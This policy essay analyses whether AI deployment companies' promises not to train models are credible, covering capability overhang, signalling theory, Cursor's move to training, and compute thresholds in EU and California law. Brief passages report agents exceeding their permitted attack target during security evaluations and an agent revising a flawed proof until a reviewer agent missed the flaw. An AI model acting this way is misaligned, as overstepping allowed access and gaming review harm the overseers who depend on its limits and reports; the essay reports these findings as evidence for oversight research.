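Benchmark results may be weak evidence of performance on messier tasks. ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and ARC Prize itself says they do not represent the complexity of the real world. Land tuned his solver on one type of puzzle. The solver also scored 94.5% on an older set that he had not used to design it, but those puzzles are of the same type, and he offers no evidence about other fields.

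Some techniques seem to work in more than one setting. *PRO-LONG* reports leading results with a searchable log on both ARC-AGI-3 and NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. But ARC Prize describes a winning entry in a 2026 competition that got its best score with all its extra components turned off.

Whole models also improve unevenly. Epoch AI's *AI in math* notes that GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. A harness that helps a model with mathematics may likewise not improve its programming.

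A little evidence comes from real research. A mathematician who tried Google's system obtained a proof that essentially settled a technical question from his own work, and the proof held up under careful checking. He said that other AI systems had failed with the same prompt. Zheng and colleagues caution against concluding much from one such trial, since nobody gave the other systems several attempts under controlled conditions.

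### The dispute over capability overhang

A capability overhang is ability that a trained model has but nobody has yet drawn out or used. If the overhang is large, capabilities could keep growing for years after the last training run, and much of that growth would come from the work of organisations that deploy models.

One critic of the AI companies argued in an online debate that unused ability accumulates in models because companies put far more effort into building the next model than into studying the current one. When OpenAI released GPT-3, for example, nobody knew most of what it could do, and people discovered it later through better prompts and scaffolds. Under many safety policies, a company must act when tests reveal a dangerous capability. If the tests reveal only part of what a model can do, it may already have such a capability, and nobody can recall a model once its weights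 are public.

Another participant thought that the overhang had stayed level or shrunk since GPT-4. Developers now use reinforcement learning to draw out the most accessible abilities, at least on tasks like those in training. This participant guessed that an impractically large amount of spending on inference might give a model the abilities of one released six to twelve months later. Others said that models often fail because they don't understand a problem, which no scaffold can fix. They added that METR had worked for a long time to improve its own scaffolds, and had gained less than if it had waited six months for better post-training from the labs.

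The critic replied that a technique is always hard to name before someone invents it, so the failure to name one is weak evidence that none is coming. The success of reasoning models supports this. Developers made them largely by training existing models further, and one of the sceptics conceded that this had revealed a substantial overhang.

The ARC-AGI-3 results came after this exchange, and each side can cite them. Within weeks of its release, Claude Opus 5 went from about 30% to nearly 100% on similar games with no change to its weights. The overhang is very large when measured from the official score but much smaller when measured from everyday products, because much of the ability was already within reach of anyone who used a model with a decent memory.

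The larger gap is the relevant one for safety testing, because an evaluator who uses a bare harness will underestimate what a customer can do with the same model. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommended a safety buffer, so that protective measures start well below the capability level that seems dangerous. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers ask what someone could get out of a model with given resources and time, since the model's absolute limit is increasingly hard to find.

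### Whether scaffolding is easier to inspect than training

Supporters of scaffolding can reply that the capability it adds is at least easier to inspect. A company can read its own prompts, programs and logs, but it can't read the changes that fine-tuning makes to billions of weights. Ought preferred process supervision partly for this reason.

Land's solver supports the reply. He published more than seven million lines of its prompts, answers and reasoning, and could sort all 39 of its failures on the public puzzles by cause. In 21 cases no attempt was right, in 17 GPT-5.2 failed to select a correct attempt, and in one the solver stopped too early because its first attempts agreed. Someone improving the system would therefore know where to start, which would be much harder to work out from 39 wrong answers by a single model.

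He also found that the approach a person could follow most easily did not work best. When he asked a model to identify the objects in a grid, then the transformation, and then the answer, information got lost between the stages and the attempts became too alike. Detailed instructions about how to reason also lowered performance on the hardest puzzles.

Astra's better harness is also less transparent. In the Standard harness, everything the model carries forward is in its visible notes, which record details such as its position and next few moves. The Provider Adapter also keeps private reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see, and it produced higher scores for less money. A company that cared only about results would choose the adapter. Claude's near-perfect score with a plain log file suggests that hidden memory is not essential, although a log of what the model did doesn't show everything it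 considered.

Having other models check a model's work can make errors harder to find. Zheng and colleagues describe cases in which an agent that could not repair a flawed proof kept revising it until the reviewer agent no longer noticed the flaw. They say this is relatively rare, but that people also find such arguments hard to untangle. A reader who saw that the proof had passed review would trust it too much.

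None of these studies directly compares scaffolding with further training. A fair test would compare two systems of equal ability, one improved by each method, by counting how many of each system's errors people could find in an hour. The evidence so far supports only the claim that scaffolding helps people locate the step that failed. Scaffolding does much less to explain why the model failed there, and a company can get the same help by putting a further-trained model inside a scaffold.

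### An unchanged model can become more dangerous

Risk also depends on what people connect a model to and what they permit it to do, even if the model is no more capable than before. In the medical trial example, a researcher who reads "13%" in a draft may check the table and correct it. If the company lets the system update a hospital's treatment guidelines by itself, the same mistake could affect patients before anyone sees it.

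Tools can let a model carry out tasks as well as supply knowledge. Davidson and colleagues mention researchers who connected a language model to robotic equipment for making chemicals. Goemans and colleagues add that governments could combine models with secret data, such as undisclosed software flaws. They also cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built an elaborate scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025 and used it for attacks. Anthropic had already trained and tested the model the group used, so it would have had to foresee the scaffold to prevent the attacks.

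Safeguards matter too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will go beyond the target it is allowed to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and that Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own models, but if the result is accurate, a company that had promised not to upgrade would have kept the model more likely to overstep and depended on safeguards to restrain it.

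A model with more users will tend to make more serious mistakes, even when nobody changes its tools or permissions. Suppose it makes one serious mistake in every million actions. A small company whose users trigger 1,000 actions a day can expect one such mistake in a little under three years. If the company grows to ten million actions a day, it can expect ten a day.

Those mistakes may also happen at the same time. If many organisations rely on the same model, they share its flaws, and a failure in one automated system can cause failures in others. Buying from several suppliers helps less than it might seem to, because different models can make the same mistake. On one of Land's puzzles, all the models made the same wrong assumption about a colour key, and their answers converged so quickly that the solver stopped looking for alternatives.

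A no-scaling policy leaves all these decisions to the deployment organisation. Goemans and colleagues think most companies that build on frontier models do not meaningfully advance what AI can do, and that it may not be useful to ask them to do the same safety work as frontier developers. They make an exception for a company whose system is much more capable than the model inside it, particularly in programming, AI research or cybersecurity. Such a company should test its own system for dangerous abilities, because the supplier tested only the model and could not predict everything customers would build around it.

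## Whether a promise not to train says anything, and whether such promises last

A deployment organisation can promise not to train its own models even if it intends to do so one day, so outsiders need some reason beyond the promise itself to believe it. The economists Thomas Schelling and Michael Spence described different ways to provide such a reason.

### Binding oneself and revealing oneself

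Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) gives the example of a buyer who would like to pay $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. If he just announces that he will pay no more, the seller has no reason to believe him, because he would obviously rather pay $17,000 than lose the house. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, and the seller can work this out without knowing anything about his character.

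Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) examines how people reveal what others can't see. In a simple version of its model, able workers produce 2 units and other workers produce 1, and employers can't tell them apart. Education teaches nothing useful, but able workers find it easier, so a level *y* of education costs them *y*/2 and costs the others *y*. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches a required level and 1 to everyone else. If that level is between 1 and 2, the extra pay covers an able worker's cost but nobody else's. Only able workers will then reach the required level, so employers can rely on it as a sign of ability.

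A promise not to train could show outsiders what the firm wants, as in Spence's account, or bind the firm even if it later wants something else, as in Schelling's. Schelling's buyer pays nothing if his bet works, whereas a deployment organisation gives up any profit from training for as long as it keeps its promise, even if it is sincere.

### What the promise costs two kinds of firm

Suppose two start-ups each have a few million dollars. One thinks that building stronger models is dangerous, and the other would build them as soon as it was profitable. Both promise not to, and being believed is worth $2 million to each, perhaps because a safety-minded funder would give it a grant. Neither could afford a frontier training run anyway, so neither gives anything up by promising. If outsiders thought beforehand that half of such start-ups were sincere, they should still think so after hearing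 the promises, because every start-up has the same reason to make one.

Now suppose the two firms are rich enough to train, and that a model of their own would bring each $30 million in profit. The sincere firm also cares about the danger, and would give up $25 million to avoid adding to it. In millions of dollars:

| | Sincere firm | Insincere firm |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of being believed | +10 | +10 |
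| Profit given up | −30 | −30 |
| Value the firm places on not adding to the danger | +25 | 0 |
| Result of promising and keeping the promise | +5 | −20 |

Only the sincere firm gains by promising, so here the promise is informative. In general, outsiders can infer intent from a promise when the benefit of being believed is more than a sincere firm's net cost but less than an insincere firm's, here $5 million and $30 million. If the benefit rose to $40 million, both firms would promise and outsiders would again learn nothing.

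The table assumes that a firm that makes the promise has to keep it. But an insincere firm could promise, collect the $10 million and train in secret. If outsiders discover one breach in four, the penalty has to be more than $40 million to make lying unprofitable.

It takes a higher penalty to deter a firm that promised sincerely but later changed its mind or came under new owners. The firm already has the $10 million, so it weighs the $30 million from training against a one-in-four chance of the penalty. Only a penalty above $120 million would deter it. A penalty can therefore be large enough to stop a liar from promising but far too small to stop a sincere firm from breaking its promise later.

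Existing penalties are much smaller. California's SB-53 requires some frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A fine of that size would not deter a firm with $30 million at stake, even if every breach came to light.

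### When the cost arrives later

A start-up's promise can become expensive if the start-up grows. Suppose it has a one-in-ten chance of being large enough in five years to make $30 million from its own model. If the promise will still bind the firm at that point, its expected cost to an insincere founder today is $3 million. This exceeds the $2 million benefit of being believed, so the insincere founder won't make the promise. A sincere founder expects a net cost of only $0.5 million and will make it.

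With these figures, the promise is informative only if the chance of growing that large is above one in fifteen. A start-up that tells investors it expects to be enormous can't also claim that it gives up nothing by making a lasting promise.

However, this calculation works only if the promise still holds in five years. If the founder can drop it without penalty once training becomes profitable, the expected cost of making it is zero, and an insincere founder will make it too. Outsiders therefore learn almost nothing about a small company from a promise it can revise whenever it likes, even if its founders are sincere.

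### Four ways to pay for a signal

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, sorts costly signals by when the sender incurs the cost. It is mainly about governments that want to convince each other of their intentions in AI, but the scheme also fits companies. The last column of this table applies it to a no-scaling policy.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example from CSET | Equivalent for a deployment organisation |
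|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it backs down | A public commitment to test models | A public pledge not to train |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens | Large investments in testing facilities | Paying for an outside review of its systems before launch |
| Installment costs | In the future, for as long as the policy lasts | Long-term verification, or accounts of how a data centre uses its chips | Buying suppliers' models every year when its own would be cheaper |
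| Reducible costs | At the start, though it can earn the money back | Investment in models that people can interpret | Building software whose steps users can check |

A public pledge constrains a company only if somebody is watching. Customers and journalists would notice if Microsoft broke one, but a start-up with a few thousand users could quietly delete the pledge from its website. A sunk cost, such as paying for an outside review, shows that a company takes safety seriously, but it doesn't make training a model next year any less attractive, because the money is gone either way.

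The costs of a no-scaling policy most closely resemble installment costs. CSET put Anthropic's 2022 decision to hold back Claude in this category because Anthropic could not later recover what it lost by waiting. Observers can see such a cost only after the company has paid some of it, so the signal grows stronger with time. A company that has passed up profitable training for five years is more believable than one that made its promise last week.

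Reducible costs look promising for small companies. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, tested all four kinds of costly signal in experiments and found that each could make a sender more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. Ought's investment in inspectable steps was a reducible cost, since Elicit could earn it back from researchers who wanted to check their answers. But if customers will pay for inspectable steps, a company that cares only about money will build them too. Inspectable steps are also poor evidence about whether a company trains models, because it can put a model it trained itself inside the same software.

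*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests asking how easily someone could send such a signal without doing what it stands for. "We only apply existing models" does badly on this test, because outsiders rarely see what a company does to a model after downloading it. The paper also asks how a signal's meaning depends on context and how perverse incentives change it over time. If funders started to reward this promise, many companies that had never thought of training would adopt it, and it would soon convey very little.

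### From buying models to training them: Cursor

No deployment organisation appears to have made a no-scaling pledge, so there is no record of how well such pledges last. But some companies have used other people's models for a while, and Cursor is probably the most instructive example.

Cursor is a program that uses AI models to help software developers write and review code. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) dates the company behind it to 2022 and attributes the program's early popularity to letting developers choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. So for most of its first three years the company was a deployment organisation, though it doesn't seem to have promised to remain one.

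On 29 October 2025, Cursor released its own model, Composer 1. Willison (2025), in *Composer*, reported that he could find no way to use it outside Cursor's product. The next version, Composer 1.5, used more than 20 times as much reinforcement learning. For Composer 2, released in March 2026, Cursor also continued the pre-training of an existing model.

Cursor did not mention that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from a Chinese company. Employees of that company discovered this by examining Composer 2. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), a Cursor employee then said that roughly a quarter of the pre-training came from Kimi and that Cursor had done the rest. A Cursor co-founder called the omission "a miss".

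If Cursor had promised never to train a model from scratch, Composer 2 would not have broken the promise, even though Cursor did about three-quarters of the training. A promise not to post-train would have ruled out Composer 2. Outsiders learned about the base model only because people who knew Kimi well had a reason to look. They might never notice if a deployment organisation fine-tuned a less distinctive model.

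According to The Decoder, Cursor wanted its own model because it was buying models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sold coding tools to the same developers. These competitors set a large part of Cursor's costs, and they could also subsidise their own products. Cursor reportedly estimated that a developer with a $200 monthly subscription to Anthropic's Claude Code could use about $5,000 worth of computing. Cursor was already losing money on its individual subscribers and relied on business customers to make up for it.

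Composer 2 did much to solve this problem. At list prices, a job with ten million tokens (fragments of text) of input and one million of output would cost $75 on Claude Opus 4.6 and $7.50 on the standard version of Composer 2. On Cursor's own coding test, Composer 2 scored 61.3, compared with 58.2 for Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The test may favour Cursor's model, but even a somewhat worse model would be attractive at a tenth of the price. If Cursor had promised not to train, it would have given up most of that saving on every job.

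There was also a technical reason. A company that controls both the model and the harness can train the model to work inside the harness, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* argues that users then get the strengths of both. This would tempt any deployment organisation with a good harness to train its own model, even if its suppliers never competed with it.

In April 2026, Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI that February. Cursor wrote that it had wanted to push its training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute". The deal gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or else pay $10 billion for their joint work. By May, about seven months after Composer 1 came out, Cursor and SpaceX's AI division were training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times the total computing power.

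SpaceX agreed in June to buy Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, for $60 billion in shares (Shah and Kalia, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), the purpose was to give SpaceX a strong coding agent to compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. The sale closed on 14 August, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Cursor told its users that it would now have access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips and could build stronger models that were cheaper to run. It presented Grok 4.6, released that week, as an early example of what the two companies could build together.

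### OpenAI's threat to leave

Two weeks after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, under a contract that let it cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated 28 August 2026, OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed, and to provide no future models in the meantime. OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also wanted to be sure that customers would use its coming model, Astra, as those terms required.

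Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, replied that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic and that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". Musk responded that he couldn't care less.

The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, and on 30 November SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reported that Grok Build's terminal tool now also ran models from Anthropic and Google. On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps Grok Build's access and adds the GPT-6 models, including Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported that the deal has stronger protections governing the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, but neither company disclosed the financial terms.

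OpenAI did not explain why it changed its mind, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. Clubic repeats unconfirmed guesses by TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public, or that SpaceX hoped to rent computing power to it. The new protections may also really have met OpenAI's concerns. Whatever the reason, OpenAI announced a firm intention, citing safety among its reasons, and replaced it with nearly the opposite policy a little over three months later.

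Cursor had been training models for ten months when OpenAI gave notice, and OpenAI gave notice because of a sale that followed from Cursor's wish to train more. Losing its supplier therefore cannot be why Cursor started training. The earlier pressures were prices, competition and product quality. The dispute does give other deployment organisations one more reason to have their own model, because it shows that a supplier may leave.

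Cursor's case is evidence of how quickly a no-scaling promise can become harder to keep, though it doesn't show that Cursor broke one. In late 2024, Cursor would have seemed to give up almost nothing by promising never to train a large model. By the spring of 2026, keeping that promise would have meant paying competitors for every difficult task and turning down a partner with the chips it wanted.

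### Ought, Elicit and the pull of the product

Ought had noticed a weaker form of the same pull in 2022. Asked about the risks of doing research and building a product at once, its staff admitted that larger models might be the best fix for some product problems. They also explained that an impressive research demonstration may be useless to customers, while the feature customers most want may teach researchers nothing new about safety. Existing models were barely good enough to replace the paid crowd workers used in earlier experiments, which limited what the lab could learn from them. Ought therefore had some reason to want stronger models for both its product and its research.

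Ought thought the combination was beneficial overall, but called it "a tension we have to actively manage". It was then experimenting with donations from researchers who used Elicit, and thought it might later sell a more commercial product, such as a service that let research organisations run Elicit on their own documents.

Ought's staff had expected this tension to be harder to manage in a for-profit company, which Elicit has since become. As a public benefit corporation, its directors may weigh its stated social purpose against profit, but the legal form doesn't forbid the company from training models. In June 2026, almost three years after the spin-off, the founders still said Elicit chose among its suppliers' models and put its own effort into agents and software.

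Elicit's practice of leaving large training runs to others has therefore outlasted a change of owner without any pledge to support it. This is weak evidence in favour of deployment organisations, because the practice has also made commercial sense. Elicit's suppliers keep releasing better models, and it sells its skill in choosing between them. Nobody has seen what it would do if a partner offered it the chips to train its own large model, as SpaceX offered Cursor.

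### Companies that stopped because of the cost

Some companies have moved in the other direction, from training models to applying them. Character.AI, which runs chatbots with fictional personalities, once built its own large models. In August 2024 its founders left for Google, and the company announced that it would make more use of other developers' models. Its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told the Financial Times that training frontier models had become "insanely expensive", even for a very well-funded start-up. Adept, a start-up that made agents for office work, had made a similar change two months earlier, and Amazon hired its founders. Adept said that continuing to build its own foundation models would have required devoting much of its attention to raising money.

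After such a decision, a company looks from the outside like one that gave up training out of concern for safety, because it buys models, builds products and trains nothing large. But its restraint depends on the price of training, and will probably end if that price falls or a rich partner appears. Cursor described this kind of restraint shortly before its own ended, saying that a lack of computing power had held it back.

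These cases are a reason to be cautious about inferring an organisation's intentions from what it does. They also suggest that many deployment organisations will never be tempted to build frontier models, whether or not they have promised not to, because they can't raise the money.

### A limit that Microsoft accepted by contract

Microsoft is the closest example of a company that made a no-scaling commitment and could have afforded to break it. It has used OpenAI's models in its products for years. According to Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, its contract with OpenAI used to prevent it from pursuing AGI on its own and limited how much computing power it could use to train a model. The limit left room for smaller efforts, such as a language model that Microsoft trained on about 15,000 Nvidia chips and released in preview in August 2025.

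Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in October 2025, and OpenAI announced that Microsoft could now pursue AGI independently. Nine days later, Suleyman introduced a new team at Microsoft to work on what he called humanist superintelligence.

Microsoft seems to have kept to the cap on computing power in its contract with OpenAI while the cap lasted, although the full contract is not public. The cap was a binding commitment in Schelling's sense, because OpenAI had commercial reasons to object to a breach and Microsoft depended on OpenAI's models. A cap on computing power is also much easier to interpret than a promise not to build "more capable" systems.

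But the limit protected OpenAI's position, and nobody else had a right to enforce it. When OpenAI wanted Microsoft to agree to a corporate restructuring, it had a reason to give up the limit in exchange. Members of the public who thought the world was safer with one fewer large company competing had no say. Microsoft moved quickly afterwards, which also suggests that the contract had done little to change what the company wanted.

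Suppliers' ordinary terms of service work similarly on a smaller scale. OpenAI's complaint about xAI concerned a rule against using the outputs of OpenAI's models to train competing ones, and the December agreement with SpaceX strengthened such protections. A frontier developer has a strong interest in keeping its customers from becoming rivals, so it may well watch them more closely than any regulator would, though it has no reason to stop them from buying its more powerful models.

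### What Anthropic said about the frontier

People still disagree about whether Anthropic once promised not to advance the frontier. The dispute began in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and published test scores above GPT-4's. Readers on LessWrong objected that the company had promised not to do this. At least one early investor had believed, after a conversation with Amodei, that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch.

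Anthropic's public statements were weaker than that. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a March 2023 essay, it wrote that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress in that area. It also said it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, and gave its delay in releasing Claude as an example. In the same essay, it argued that safety research needed access to frontier models, which is a reason to build them. No public document containing a promise to stay behind the frontier seems to have come to light.

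The written record shows that Anthropic held Claude back and did not want to accelerate the field, but it contains no pledge. If Anthropic made one, it did so in private, to people who could not enforce it and who may have remembered it differently from the person who gave it. Even the version that the investor reported covered only launches, so Anthropic could have trained the most capable model in the world without breaking it.

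The speaker and the listener can both be honest here. A listener who hears "we don't want to push the frontier" from someone he trusts may take it as a commitment, while the speaker means it as one consideration among several. Yet some people probably gave Anthropic money, work or goodwill because of what they understood, and Anthropic kept these benefits when its policy turned out to be different. As in the earlier example, the benefit of being believed arrives before anyone can see a breach.

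Anthropic's later promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind was public and specific, but the company dropped it in February 2026. Writing a promise down is useful because it makes changes visible, but it did not prevent this one.

### How companies have scored on their written commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded sixteen companies on how well they had kept the eight commitments they made in 2023. They used a detailed scoring guide and based the grades on what each company had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

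A score of zero means the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may have excellent security and say nothing about it, which would be sensible. The scores therefore understate how much companies did, by an unknown amount. But an outsider deciding whether to believe a promise, like the researchers, has only the disclosures to go on.

Stelling and colleagues examined what AI companies promise in their safety frameworks. They scored the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with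 practices already in use.

These percentages measure how much the companies wrote down compared with a demanding standard the researchers chose, not whether they kept their commitments. Stelling and colleagues also found that the wording often makes it hard to tell whether a commitment has been kept. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it is unclear who would make the final decision. Several measure their risk relative to competitors, which would let the whole industry lower its standards together. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

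They also found that revisions had made some commitments weaker or less specific over time, without a clear justification. Companies can have good reasons to revise a safety policy, especially for technology that changes every few months. But without a list of changes and the reasons for them, an outsider can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

### How far this applies to deployment organisations

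Nearly all the companies in these studies train their own models, and they mostly promised to do things, such as test a model, protect its weights or report what they found. A no-scaling policy is a promise not to do something, so in one respect it should be easier to judge. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips for weeks or months, and its bills, contracts and staff are evidence that it happened. A company that has promised never to start one can't claim to have partly complied. This advantage mostly disappears for post-training, since a small team can fine-tune an open model within days and tell nobody.

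The term "more capable" in a deployment organisation's promise is as vague as "severe risk" in a frontier developer's, and in both cases the organisation that made the promise would interpret it.

Frontier developers get much more scrutiny than organisations that only deploy models. Researchers score frontier developers, journalists compare successive versions of their policies, and former employees speak publicly. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the press reported it immediately. A literature-search company could change its policy on training without any press coverage, so it would risk less by breaking its promise. It would usually gain less too, because most deployment organisations are unlikely to train models even without a promise, whereas a frontier developer that stops training gives up its main business.

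Cursor started as a deployment organisation, so it is a better guide than any frontier developer to what happens when that option becomes valuable. But it was an unusual deployment organisation. It sold coding tools, a market in which its suppliers competed fiercely, and it had more than a million daily users by March 2026. It is also well known because it grew so large. Thousands of companies have presumably built products on other people's models without ever trying to train a large one, and nobody seems to have counted them, so we can't infer from Cursor's history how often deployment organisations become developers. Its history does suggest that the change is most likely in companies that succeed, whose promises would matter most.

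## Terms that would make the policy checkable and costly to break

For a no-scaling promise to hold after a company succeeds, the company has to put in writing what it will limit, who will check, what the penalty for a breach will be and when the promise ends. The limit is the hardest to draft because, whatever a company agrees to measure, it can usually make its AI more capable in some way that the measure leaves out.

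### What to cap

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, is the easiest quantity to count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act, describe two ways to estimate it. A developer can multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached in practice. For many language models it can instead use

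*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10²² operations. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, and an auditor could check one against the company's bills for chips.

Governments like compute rules for a similar reason. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that large training runs need scarce chips and energy, which regulators can track. He also warns that the rules would become less effective as developers found other ways to improve their systems. Goemans and colleagues cite a method that let Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, match OpenAI's larger o3-mini by using more inference compute. A company could do that, or build a record-setting scaffold, without any training.

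Even a cap on training leaves a lot to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether to include the compute that generates artificial training data, whether to count a failed and restarted run twice, and how to treat a model that keeps learning while people use it. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, also complicates the count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticises industry recommendations that ignore the compute used to train the "teacher" model, an omission it calls the distillation loophole. The Commission's guidelines also omit this compute. A company that distilled a frontier model could therefore gain a lot of capability while reporting little compute.

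A cap on benchmark scores, like the one in METR's template, can cover a whole system, including its scaffolding. But the harness can change the score greatly, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, so the promise would have to specify the harness, the budget and the tester. It would also need new tests whenever leading systems came close to 100% on the old ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if finding a dangerous capability triggers a legal duty, a developer has a reason not to look for one. METR partly addresses this by having developers retest their stronger models at least every six months, in case someone has found better ways to use them.

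The company could instead list what it will not do, such as pre-training or reinforcement learning. Its staff would then not need to calculate anything to know what is banned. But a list written in 2022 would probably have banned training from scratch and allowed Composer 2, which Cursor built on another company's model. Adding "or any similar method" would cover such cases but would make the list vague again.

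*California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier developers, sets out sensible criteria for choosing between definitions. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute meets the first criterion better than benchmark scores do, because a company plans its training runs but can't know the scores until the system exists. A company that wants to limit both training and scaffolding will probably need a compute cap for training and tests for scaffolding.

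### Where the law separates users from makers

Under the AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the market is its provider and must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU as a whole. Providers of such models must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft or attack.

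A deployment organisation that changes someone else's model can become a provider too. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a change that uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. If the organisation doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is one-third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ for any other. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

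SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in total, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law's heaviest duties apply to frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

It is unclear how the law treats a company that fine-tunes a very large model. The law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests counting only the company's own compute. But the technical definition it refers to includes compute from the original training run. Lawfare notes that if the original run counts, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used to train Qwen, so neither Airbnb nor a regulator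 could easily tell whether Airbnb had crossed the threshold.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have covered any model made by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

| Rule | Compute that counts | Threshold for a company that modifies a model |
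|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | The modification | More than one-third of the original training compute |
| SB 53 | The original training and all modifications, though possibly only the company's own share | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The fine-tuning of a model the bill already covered | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations |

Composer 2 shows how the EU test would work. If Kimi's developer used a quarter of the pre-training compute and Cursor used the rest, Cursor used three times as much as Kimi's developer, or nine times the threshold, and would clearly count as the provider. Ordinary fine-tuning is far below the threshold, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

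A company should do more than promise to stay below the legal thresholds, because those thresholds determine who has to document and test a model, and they leave room for a great deal of post-training. A company could also split its work into several rounds that each use less than a third of the original compute, so a pledge would need to count the compute from all rounds together.

SB 53 would not enforce a deployment organisation's pledge either. The law forbids large frontier developers to mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks, and penalises them if they don't follow those frameworks. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. If a literature-search company promised never to train a large model and then trained one with 10²⁵ operations, it would break its promise, but the law would not apply to it.

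### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan think laws on frontier AI should apply to companies rather than models because models change too quickly. OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed. This small reasoning model outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but it almost certainly used too little compute for the bill to cover it. Rules about models also miss dangers that come from elsewhere in a company, such as theft of an algorithm, sabotage by an employee, or two models that are dangerous only in combination.

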